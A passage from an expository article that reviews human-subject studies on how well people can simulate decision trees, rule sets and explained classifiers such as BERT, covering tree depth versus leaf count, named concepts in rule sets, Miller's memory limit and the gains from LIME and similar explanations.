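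Another task showed that seeing the full model can mislead people about it. When participants were asked for the model's most important feature overall, they did worst with the decision tree. Many chose the feature at the root or one near a leaf, even though they had already seen in the overview which features were most important. They could presumably have followed the diagram to an answer, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it about the model as a whole.

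The overall comparison also hides a difference between the two interpretable models. In the housing survey, people predicted the decision tree's output better than that of the linear regression (p = 0.002) or the forest without a chart (p < 0.001). The tree and the forest with a chart did not differ significantly. In the education survey, people again did better with the tree than with the linear regression, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.099). Slack and colleagues also found that people did better with a tree than with a weighted sum, so most people probably find it easier to follow a chart than to multiply and add.

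## Decision trees: total size against the path followed

People simulate decision trees more accurately than weighted sums. Trees are also the models whose total size can differ most from the length of the path followed to reach a prediction. Lipton suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on total size and the other on the inference path. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues varied the two separately in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) and measured how well people used the trees.

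### The survey

The respondents were researchers in data mining and artificial intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and staff and students of informatics at the University of Rijeka in Croatia. Sixty-nine answered the first set of questions, and 52 of them completed all 98. Those 52 were 26 students, 19 experts with a PhD in data mining, and 7 other computing specialists.

Every tree sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and insect, using features such as whether the animal has feathers or gives milk. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and the longest path in each had two to seven tests. Some trees had two branches at every test, while others had three or four. To get three branches, the researchers merged features. For example, "aquatic" and "breathes" became one feature with three values: aquatic and doesn't breathe, aquatic and breathes, and terrestrial.

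Respondents used the trees for four tasks:

| Task | What the person had to do | Questions | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say which class the tree gives an animal | 30 | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features must change, which must stay the same and which don't matter for the animal to end up in another class | 18 | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Validate | Say whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 23 | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
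| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as being flightless for a bird | 8 | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The classifying task is forward simulation in Lipton's sense, because people had the whole tree in front of them. The explaining task is close to the original form of counterfactual simulation.

The researchers also recorded each question's depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer it. For a classification question, this is the length of the inference path. The same tree can be used for an easy question, with the answer one test below the root, and a harder one, with the answer at the bottom. The researchers could therefore vary the path length within the same tree, or vary the number of leaves while keeping the path length the same. They compared each person's results only with that person's own results on other questions, so differences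 in ability between people didn't affect the comparison. They also varied the order of the questions between people, so practice couldn't favor one tree.

### Longer paths took longer to follow

In the classifying task, Piltaver and colleagues ran 18 tests of whether a question that led deeper into the tree took longer to answer when the number of leaves and branches stayed the same. It took significantly longer in 13 of them, and people also rated the deeper question as harder in 16 of 18 tests. If depth made no difference, about one test in 18 would be significant by chance, and fewer after the researchers' correction for multiple tests.

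Depth had no effect on accuracy in this task, but people made so few mistakes that an effect would have been hard to detect. Experts classified 99 percent of the animals correctly, with a median time of 13 seconds. Students took about two seconds longer and were three times as likely to be wrong. Only about 50 of the 2,070 answers were wrong, fewer than two per question, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed these errors to random slips.

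Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for depth. A small effect makes sense, because a person following one path can ignore the leaves on all the others. Even so, the unused branches seem to have some effect, perhaps because a crowded diagram makes it harder to find the next test.

The gap between the two effects was smaller for validating and discovering. To check a statement about all amphibians, a person has to find every leaf labeled "amphibian". To find an unusual bird, they may have to scan the entire tree. The number of leaves seemed to matter most for discovering, but that task had only eight questions about four trees, and its results for leaves were not statistically significant.

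The results for the explaining task are harder to interpret because respondents had to click once for every level of the path, while the other tasks needed a single click. Some of the extra time on deeper questions was therefore spent clicking, so the classifying task gives cleaner evidence.

Respondents might also have classified animals from general knowledge, since anyone who reads that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose animals because everyone knows about them, so no respondent would have an advantage, but that familiarity also made this shortcut possible. If most respondents had used it, path length should have made little difference to their answer times. Depth did affect those times, which is good evidence that most respondents were following the tree.

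In the validating task, people took longer to check negated statements than positive ones and made more mistakes on them. Negation had a larger effect than the tree's depth, leaves or branches, so size did not account for all of the difficulty.

### Ratings of whole trees tracked the number of leaves

After the four tasks, respondents rated how comprehensible each of 11 trees was on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult. The researchers then calculated how strongly the average ratings correlated with various measures of the trees:

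| Measure of the tree | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes (tests and leaves together) | 0.88 |
| Depth (longest path) | 0.57 |
| Number of branches at each test | 0.17 |

With only 11 trees, these correlations are imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about zero to 0.87 for depth and 0.88 to 0.99 for the number of leaves. The number of leaves probably tracks the ratings better than depth does, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

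Side-by-side comparisons gave similar results. Respondents rated which of two trees was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. More than 90 percent preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10, and the average preference was 1.92. When both trees had 9 leaves but one was twice as deep, the average was only 0.15. About a third saw no difference, and the few with a clear preference were split about evenly between the deeper and shallower trees.

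### Why both results can hold

The ratings and the timed tasks measured different things. One rating on the scale was described as meaning that the person could use the tree at first reading, remember it easily, and explain it to someone else without looking at the diagram. That requires knowing every rule in the tree, while classifying an animal requires only one. As *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* points out, the number of rules equals the number of leaves.

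A small invented tree shows how the two come apart. It asks up to four questions, in this order:

1. Does the animal give milk? If so, it is a mammal.
2. If not, does it have feathers? If so, it is a bird.
3. If not, does it have fins? If so, it is a fish.
4. If not, does it have a backbone? If so, it is a reptile, and otherwise an insect.

A second tree sorts animals into the same five classes but starts by asking whether the animal is warm-blooded. If it is, the tree asks about milk to separate mammals from birds. If it isn't, the tree asks about fins, and then, for animals without fins, about a backbone. Suppose that a person has to classify 100 animals, made up as follows:

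| Class | Animals | Tests in the first tree | Tests in the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Bird | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Fish | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Reptile | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Insect | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average per animal | | 1.95 | 2.15 |

Both trees have five leaves and four tests, so they take the same amount of reading and remembering. The same holds for any two trees with equal numbers of leaves if every test has two branches, because the number of tests is then one less than the number of leaves. Equal size also explains why people had so little preference between the two nine-leaf trees in the survey. Every test in those trees had three branches, so each tree had four tests, whatever its depth.

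A person classifying a reptile will take longer with the first tree. But over all 100 animals, that tree needs fewer tests on average, although it is deeper, because half of the animals need only one test. Depth is therefore a poor guide to the work of following a path or of reading the whole tree. It gives the length of the longest path, which few inputs may follow, and it doesn't determine how much there is to read.

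Suppose someone extends the first tree by splitting reptiles from amphibians and insects from mollusks. The tree grows from five leaves to seven and from four tests to six. Classifying a mammal still takes one test, so half of the classifications are no slower than before, but a person who wants to learn the whole tree has to read 50% more tests.

Piltaver and colleagues similarly concluded that a tree should put the most important information and the most common cases near the top, and leave rare cases to longer paths. They also proposed a measure that reflects this. It adds up the number of branches at every test on the path from the root to each leaf, then averages these sums, weighting each leaf by the share of training examples that end there. In the first tree, every test has two branches, so the measure is twice the average path length, or 3.9.

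This measure describes the average path, not the total size, yet its correlation with the ratings was 0.94, almost as high as that of the number of leaves. This is probably because larger trees in the survey also tended to have longer paths, which makes it difficult to tell from 11 ratings whether people were responding to size or path length. The comparison of nine-leaf trees separates the two better because it kept the number of leaves the same, but it included only one pair of trees.

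### More branches at each test

A designer can shorten every path by giving each test more branches. With two branches at each test, a tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, but with three it can have 81. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build more accurate trees whose paths have no more than about four tests. Each test can divide one feature's values into several ranges, such as ages under 20, from 20 to 60, and over 60. On 21 datasets, these trees had higher average accuracy than the other single trees tested under the same depth limit, but they also had more leaves.

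Park and colleagues treat path length as a proxy for the effort of inspecting a prediction, arguing that people usually look at one prediction at a time. The survey supports this for the number of tests, but it also suggests that tests with more branches take longer. On nontrivial questions, adding branches slowed people down at classifying, explaining and validating, even when the number of tests on the path stayed the same. For classifying and explaining, the evidence for this effect was stronger than for an effect of the number of leaves. Four tests with three branches each are therefore probably more work than four with two, though the survey's merged features may have been harder to read than ranges of a single number.

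Respondents also disagreed about which kind of tree they preferred. When they compared two nine-leaf trees, one with two branches at each test and one with three, 42 percent saw little or no difference. The rest had clear preferences, split evenly between the deeper two-branch tree and the shallower three-branch tree. The three-branch tree had only half as many tests, so most people should have chosen it if the number of tests were all that mattered.

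### Earlier studies of size and format

Two studies from 2011 had already asked people to use or judge models of different sizes.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a classification model: decision tables, decision trees with two branches at each test, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions can combine several features. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, and in the kind tested, exactly one entry applies to any input. The participants were business students who had never worked with any of these formats. The researchers measured how accurately, quickly and confidently they classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

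Participants did significantly better with decision tables than with the other formats on all three measures, and most found tables the easiest to use. So a model's format can matter as well as its size. Tables may have helped because a person only has to find the one entry that applies, although the experiment wasn't designed to isolate that explanation.

*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014), in which Piltaver and colleagues planned their own survey, reports that the business students were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. It also reports that the students found logical questions, such as checking a statement, considerably harder than classifying a case. But Piltaver's respondents were almost as accurate at checking statements as at classifying, perhaps because of their training or because their statements, which were about animals, were simpler.

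The other study, by Allahyari and Lavesson, asked people for their opinions instead of having them answer questions about the models. As Piltaver and colleagues describe it, 50 students saw pairs of models and said which was more understandable. The models came from three methods that produce trees and three that produce rules. Students generally found trees more understandable than rules, and on at least one of the two datasets they found more complex models less understandable. Even so, later researchers have cited the study as evidence that larger models can be easier to interpret.

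Freitas argued that size alone is a poor measure of comprehensibility, because larger models can seem easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues point out that the trees in that study were simple, and suggest that students probably found them less comprehensible because the trees contradicted what the students already knew.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) separates comprehensibility from plausibility, which a rating can mix together. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Only comprehensibility is close to simulatability. Allahyari and Lavesson's students never had to work out an output, so any preference they showed for larger models matters less for simulatability and may reflect plausibility alone.

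In the later survey, ratings depended on names and presentation as well as size. Respondents rated a tree as more comprehensible when its features and classes had meaningful names (an average preference of 1.54), although the tests and paths were identical. Their preference for a colored diagram over the same tree in plain text (2.31) was stronger than their preference for 4 leaves over 10. The researchers didn't measure whether names or diagrams also made people faster or more accurate.

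### How far the survey extends

The trees in the survey were small, with at most 20 nodes, and on average respondents rated none of them as difficult to comprehend. Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalizing to large trees, and the effect of the number of leaves is the result most likely to change. A tree with 11 leaves fits on one screen, so a person can see at a glance where each branch leads, but following even a short path through a tree with 1,000 leaves may involve scrolling or turning pages. Total size could therefore slow down classification much more in a large tree than it did in the survey.

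The respondents also all had some training in computing, and experience made a difference on the harder tasks. Experts got 96 percent of the explaining questions and 89 percent of the discovering questions right, compared with 83 and 64 percent for students. Even the students did far better at classifying than the online participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment, who got a tree's output right 77 percent of the time. But those participants also had unfamiliar features named with letters and some paths of ten or more tests, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training.

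Respondents were not paid. After each task, they saw how their results compared with the best, average and worst so far, and in interviews they said this had turned the survey into a competition. The competition probably made them more careful than people who earn a flat fee, and it may be one reason there were so few mistakes to analyze. On the three harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall as questions got deeper, but the decline wasn't statistically significant. The survey therefore shows that a longer path takes more time, which is part of Lipton's criterion, but not how long a path can get before people stop reaching the right answer.

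## Rule sets: which kinds of added complexity slow people down

A decision tree can grow by gaining leaves or longer paths, and longer paths seemed to slow people down more. A rule set can also grow by defining new concepts or mentioning the same feature in several rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much each kind of growth slowed people down, using decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. A conference paper from the same year, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, reports the same experiments.

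### Food and medicine for aliens

The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, but they told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one likes to eat in various settings, such as on weekends or when laughing. Other participants did the same kind of task with symptoms and drugs instead of settings and foods.

Participants had no prior knowledge of what an alien would want to eat on a rainy day, so they had to use the rules. Every question involved a different alien, so participants couldn't apply one alien's preferences to the next. A list on the screen showed which foods were grains, spices and so on. Each drug's name began with the same letter as its class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics) to make drugs about as easy to sort as foods.

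The logic was identical for food and medicine. The researchers included both to check whether the results would hold whether a mistake seemed merely unpleasant or dangerous.

### One rule set and three tasks

One of the researchers' examples has two rules:

- If the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains.
- If the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, it wants dairy or vegetables.

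Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. In the forward simulation task, a participant has to recommend something the alien will like. Only the first rule applies, so either spices or vegetables with grains would be correct.

In the verification task, the participant sees a recommended meal, such as carrots and rice, and says whether it would satisfy the alien. Carrots are vegetables and rice is a grain, so the answer is yes.

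In the counterfactual task, the participant says whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change if, for example, the weather were rainy instead of sunny. In the rain, only the second rule applies, and the carrots satisfy it, so the answer is no. If the meal had been pepper and rice, the alien would have liked it on the sunny day but not on the rainy one.

Participants didn't know whether the original meal was a good one, so they had to work out both cases.

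### What the researchers varied

The experiments varied three properties of the rule sets:

- Size: a rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms. The researchers lengthened the outputs and not the conditions because people can skim conditions for the words that apply, but have to read an output in full.
- New concepts, or "cognitive chunks": a rule set contained 1, 3 or 5 of these, each a combination of conditions that could come up more than once. An explicit concept has a name and a line that defines it. In an example from an earlier study by the same group, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing, and other rules then refer to "windy". If the concept is implicit, those rules spell out "checking the news or coughing" instead.
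- Repetition: the conditions that described the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a rule set of six lines. More repetition means more lines that might apply.

### New concepts cost the most time

The researchers ran six experiments, one for each property in each domain. They recruited 150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk for each experiment, or 900 in total, paid each participant $3, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second.

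Lage and colleagues analyzed responses from only 367 people, between 52 and 70 per experiment. Nearly all the others had failed to get a full set of three practice questions right. Some were probably rushing to get paid, but the researchers also think the tasks were hard for laypeople. The results therefore describe people who could already follow a short rule set.

The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly, and to their ratings of difficulty on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard):

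| Change | Seconds, food | Seconds, medicine | Difficulty, food | Difficulty, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Concepts implicit, not explicit | −7.9 | −13.0 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| One more repetition | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Over the ranges tested, going from one concept to five slowed people by about 24 seconds. Going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from two output terms to five added 5 to 7. Going from two repetitions to five added 3 to 6 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

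After a strict correction for the number of tests, the effect of concepts on time was significant in both domains, but the effects of lines and output terms were significant only for medicine. (Lage and colleagues write that this was true only for food, but their p-values show the opposite.)

The comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite fair, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip many of the added lines. New concepts therefore added reasoning steps, while new lines mostly made the rule set longer. The extra time may come from those steps rather than from concepts themselves. Testing rule sets with added definitions that participants don't need would help to separate these two explanations.

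The earlier study also casts doubt on the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues tested only verification, and analyzed 452 of the 600 people they recruited. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds for food and 3.3 for medicine, about three times as much as in 2019. Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added 26 to 30 seconds, while going from one concept to five added 18 to 34. Each repetition added a little over 2 seconds, and this effect was significant for food.

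Both studies found that new concepts slow people down a lot, while repetition slows them only a little. Whether new concepts slow people more than added length does probably depends on how many of the extra lines they can skip.

Lage and colleagues conclude from this that limiting the length of rules and the number of new concepts may help people more than reducing the overlap between rules, which researchers who train decision sets have often tried to do. This advice doesn't apply to models that add up the contributions of overlapping rules.

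None of the changes to the rule sets significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 study, probably because participants were told to put accuracy first and could take as long as they needed. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower because people preferred to guess before time ran out.

### Simulation was the fastest task

Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, depending on the experiment, and the counterfactual task took 9 to 21 seconds longer. People also rated the counterfactual task as harder than simulation. In the experiments on size, the gap was about one point, larger than the gap between rule sets of 2 lines and 10 lines.

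People were also less accurate on the counterfactual task. In the medical version of the size experiment, a person with a 90 percent chance of answering a simulation question correctly would have had about a 69 percent chance on the counterfactual version, even though it was a yes-or-no question, which a guesser would get right half the time.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people did the other two tasks by simulating the model first and then making a comparison. Simulation may also have been quick because any acceptable recommendation counted as correct. A participant who saw that the alien wanted spices could stop without reading the rest of the output.

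Because the kinds of complexity had similar effects in all three tasks, Lage and colleagues suggest that future experiments could save money by using only the simulation task. This is reasonable for comparing decision sets with one another, but it could miss other differences. For example, Slack and colleagues found a clear gap between logistic regression and a neural network only when they changed the input.

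### Why were named concepts slower?

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster in the 2019 study, and 12 to 15 seconds faster in the 2018 study, when concepts were left implicit rather than named. The researchers had expected names to help, because a name makes the rules shorter.

One possible reason is that each named concept adds a line for its definition, which meant three extra lines on average in these experiments. At the 2018 rate of added time per line, these would account for 10 or 11 seconds, most of the difference. At the 2019 rate, they would account for only 3 or 4 seconds, so something else must have slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

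The design also limited how much names could help. Each named concept appeared only twice outside its definition, so naming it saved little reading. People also had to look up a name like "windy" because it gives no hint that it refers to coughing. Names could help more if they were familiar or appeared often. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study by Schmid and others in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

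### Miller's limit and caps on model size

The idea of a cognitive chunk goes back to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven". Miller reported that people can repeat back about nine binary digits, or about five one-syllable words drawn from a list of 1,000. The five words carry about 50 bits of information and the nine digits only 9, so short-term memory is limited mainly by the number of items, which Miller called chunks, rather than by the amount of information.

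People can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. The sequence 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, too many for most people to repeat. But if they split it into groups of three and write each group as a digit from 0 to 7, it becomes 504716, which is easy to remember.

Sidney Smith taught schemes like this to 20 people. After five or ten minutes of study, they could remember more binary digits than before, but fewer than expected. Miller concluded that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose part of the next group while they are still translating the last one. Smith practiced until he could repeat about 40 digits.

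Participants may have been slow with named concepts partly because they had to learn new definitions for each alien and never had time for translating names into definitions to become automatic.

Miller's number is weak support for limiting a model to about seven rules or features, though researchers sometimes cite it as a reason to do so.

Miller's limit applies to what people can remember without looking. Someone simulating a model usually has it in front of them and only has to remember intermediate results. For a weighted sum, they may only need to remember a running total, however many features the model has. For a rule set with five named concepts, they may need to remember which of the five are true. The limit is therefore a better argument against models with many intermediate results than against long models.

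The size of a chunk also depends on what a person has learned. A doctor may treat a familiar group of symptoms as one item, while a layperson has to remember each symptom separately. So a rule set that is within one person's limit could exceed another's.

Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare a theory that puts the limit at about four units with one that puts it at about seven, and argue that part of the difference comes from what each theory counts. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who were prevented from rehearsing recalled only about three chunks. Miller himself suspected that the number seven appeared so often in psychology by coincidence.

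The alien experiments can't show whether there is a threshold either. They tested no more than five concepts, and the analysis assumed that each concept added the same amount of time.

Caps on size can still be useful. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) limits both the number of conditions in each rule and the total across all rules. The total counts every condition, so "if A and B, or if C" has a complexity of three. But the right limits depend on the people and the task, so they can't be taken from a general fact about memory.

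### Letting response times choose the model

Researchers can time people on several models and keep the one those people simulate fastest, instead of picking a measure of model size in advance. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*.

They first trained 500 decision trees on each of several datasets and considered only those above a set accuracy. They then gave each tree they tested a score based on how quickly people could work out its output:

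score = longest allowed time − average response time

A tree that took longer than the limit scored zero. All the remaining trees counted as accurate enough, so the best tree was the one with the highest score.

Testing hundreds of trees on people would have cost too much, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict response times for untested trees from their similarity to tested ones. In each round, they subtracted the uncertainty in each prediction from the predicted time and tested the tree with the lowest result. For example, they would test a tree predicted to take 22 seconds, give or take 6, before one predicted to take 20 seconds, give or take 2, because the first has a better chance of producing very fast responses.

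The researchers tracked four measures of size: the number of nodes, the average path length, the number of features in the whole tree, and the average number of features on a path. In computer simulations, the best model by one measure could rank far down by another, so using the wrong measure can lead to a poor choice of model.

They then ran ten rounds with graduate students and postdocs in machine learning. Response times fell on both datasets, by more than practice alone seemed to explain. The search arrived at trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for predicting whether a mushroom was edible, and at trees with the fewest features for predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

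This suggests that no single measure of size is best for every dataset, but the evidence is weak. Only nine people took part for the mushroom dataset and seven for the census dataset, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Each search also ran only once with people, so another run might have ended with a different kind of tree.

In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds with a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds with a tree with long paths. Times varied too much between people to show which tree was faster to use, and a larger online experiment would have been expensive. The students and postdocs gave more consistent results because the same people tested every tree.

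Lage, Ross and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) gives some support for this, although it measured preferences rather than speed. Participants compared four ways of writing rules for loan and fraud decisions, and answered 92 to 100 percent of the comprehension questions correctly with each. But finance and risk staff preferred a "directional" rule in 57 percent of their assessments, while AI researchers preferred it in only 18 percent and mostly chose rules based on points.

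## Classifiers too large to step through: predicting them from explanations

The networks that people worked through by hand had a few dozen weights. BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, has about 110 million parameters in its smaller standard version. At five seconds a step, a person would need about 35 years to use each parameter once, and BERT uses most of them again for every word in a text. The language models of 2026 are much larger.

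To test people on models like this, researchers give them an explanation instead of the calculation, such as a list of the words that contributed most to the output, and ask them to predict the output. These models already fail Lipton's criterion, so the experiment measures simulatability in the newer sense, which is a property of the explanation and the model together. Participants may do badly because the explanation is poor or because the model is erratic. They may also do well with a useless explanation if the model is easy to predict anyway. The most informative result is therefore usually the gain, which is participants' accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without one.

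### How an explanation can give away the answer

In the original forward simulation task, people see the explanation while they predict. This works well for the apartment model, because the same weights apply to every apartment and the person still has to do the sum. But a program usually explains a large model's output for one input, after running the model on it. A LIME explanation, for example, normally includes the output that its small linear model predicts. As Hase and Bansal point out, a participant who sees that number can usually copy the answer from it.

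This problem, answer leakage, makes a high score meaningless. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, note that any explanation that leaks the output would get a perfect score. Even an explanation without numbers can leak the output. If every highlighted word in a movie review is praise, most people will guess that the output was "positive".

Researchers can keep explanations from leaking the model's answer by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another, or by explaining the output for one input and then asking about an edited version of it. Some recent experiments do neither. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted how a model had classified a text while looking at the explanation for that same text. The models were right on 80 to 90 percent of the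 texts, so anyone who recognized the topic of a news article would usually have predicted the model's label without an explanation.

### Movie reviews and incomes, before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment was an early attempt to measure how much explanations improve people's predictions of a model's outputs, without letting the explanations give those outputs away. Its models are now out of date, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same design to language models that explain their own outputs.

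One model labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The income model was a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units each, but the connections between those layers alone require 5,000 operations, which would take a person about seven hours at five seconds each.

The researchers tested five kinds of explanation:

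- LIME listed five words or features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, a set of words or values that almost always leads to the same output.
- A decision boundary explanation showed a short series of edits that would reverse the output.
- A prototype explanation showed the most similar case from a stored set. This requires a network that classifies by such comparisons, so people in this group were predicting a different model from everyone else.
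- A composite explanation combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and again predicted the model's outputs for the same new inputs, which came without explanations.

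In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation and then with one, which covered only the original input. The edit had an even chance of reversing the output.

These are the gains in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data, so each response counts twice in the table.

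| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

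Only two of the 20 gains are statistically significant: LIME on incomes (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). If no explanation helped, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance, so the evidence for either is weak. But the margins of error are so wide that most of the other explanations could also have had a useful effect that the experiment did not detect.

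Colin and colleagues criticized the design because everyone predicted without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the gain. In the forward test, people also saw the 16 examples again, which might have helped them even without explanations. But some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which would have made a good explanation look less useful.

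One test item shows how an explanation can help people predict a classifier's output. The review model had labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. These weights suggested that the label would stay positive, and it did. Among the people who saw LIME or prototype explanations for this item, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

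In another item, "bittersweet" became "teary", two other words changed, and the output switched to negative. Anchor's rule for the original review was that it contained "bittersweet". That rule doesn't apply once the word is gone, so it couldn't help anyone predict the new output. Only 7 of 13 people got this item right after seeing explanations.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. These ratings did not predict whether they would get the edited version right. For the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. A small relationship is still possible, but the composite explanations had no clear benefit despite receiving some of the highest ratings.

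### Editing reviews to mislead a small model and a large one

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) compared a linear model with BERT, both trained to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, compared with 88 percent for the linear model and 90 percent for BERT, so participants couldn't predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

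The linear model is a logistic regression that multiplies each word's weight by a score based on how often the word appears in the review. Its form is simple, but its vocabulary probably runs to thousands of words, so it is much larger than the two-feature apartment model.

The experiment had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they guessed the model's output and then had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in that output. They could reword the review but not change the experience it described. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. Most groups also saw highlighted words as an explanation after making their guess on each training review, but no group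 saw explanations on the test reviews.

The editing task is close to the original form of counterfactual simulation. Participants earned a bonus for each correct guess and a larger one for each output they reversed.

For BERT, the researchers tested two methods that explain one output at a time: LIME and integrated gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. They also trained a second linear model to imitate BERT, using BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. This model agreed with BERT 88 percent of the time. One group saw highlights based on its weights. Another group saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class.

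None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the output. Accuracy was between 53 and 61 percent in every group, slightly above chance. Showing the linear model's own weights raised accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.1 to 6.7. This result doesn't conflict with the apartment results, because here the weights were hidden while people guessed. Using them would have meant remembering the weights of many words and adding them up across a whole review.

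The editing task did separate the explanations. The table shows how much further people lowered the model's confidence than a group with no explanations, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Explanation | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Its own weights | 13.8 (7.6 to 19.9) | 2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT | LIME | −0.3 (−6.4 to 5.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
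| BERT | Integrated gradients | 6.7 (0.7 to 12.6) | 1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT | Imitation's weights | 11.7 (5.7 to 17.7) | 5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT | Imitation's weights and word list | 19.1 (13.3 to 25.0) | 14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

Arora and colleagues describe the effect of the linear weights on the test reviews as significant, but its interval includes zero. Only the word list had a clear benefit that lasted after the explanations were removed. People reversed BERT's output on 32 percent of test reviews if they had seen the list earlier, compared with 12 percent if they had seen no explanation.

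Participants shown LIME's highlights followed them, but BERT's confidence fell no further than it did for people without highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most highlighted fifth of its words 67 percent of the time.

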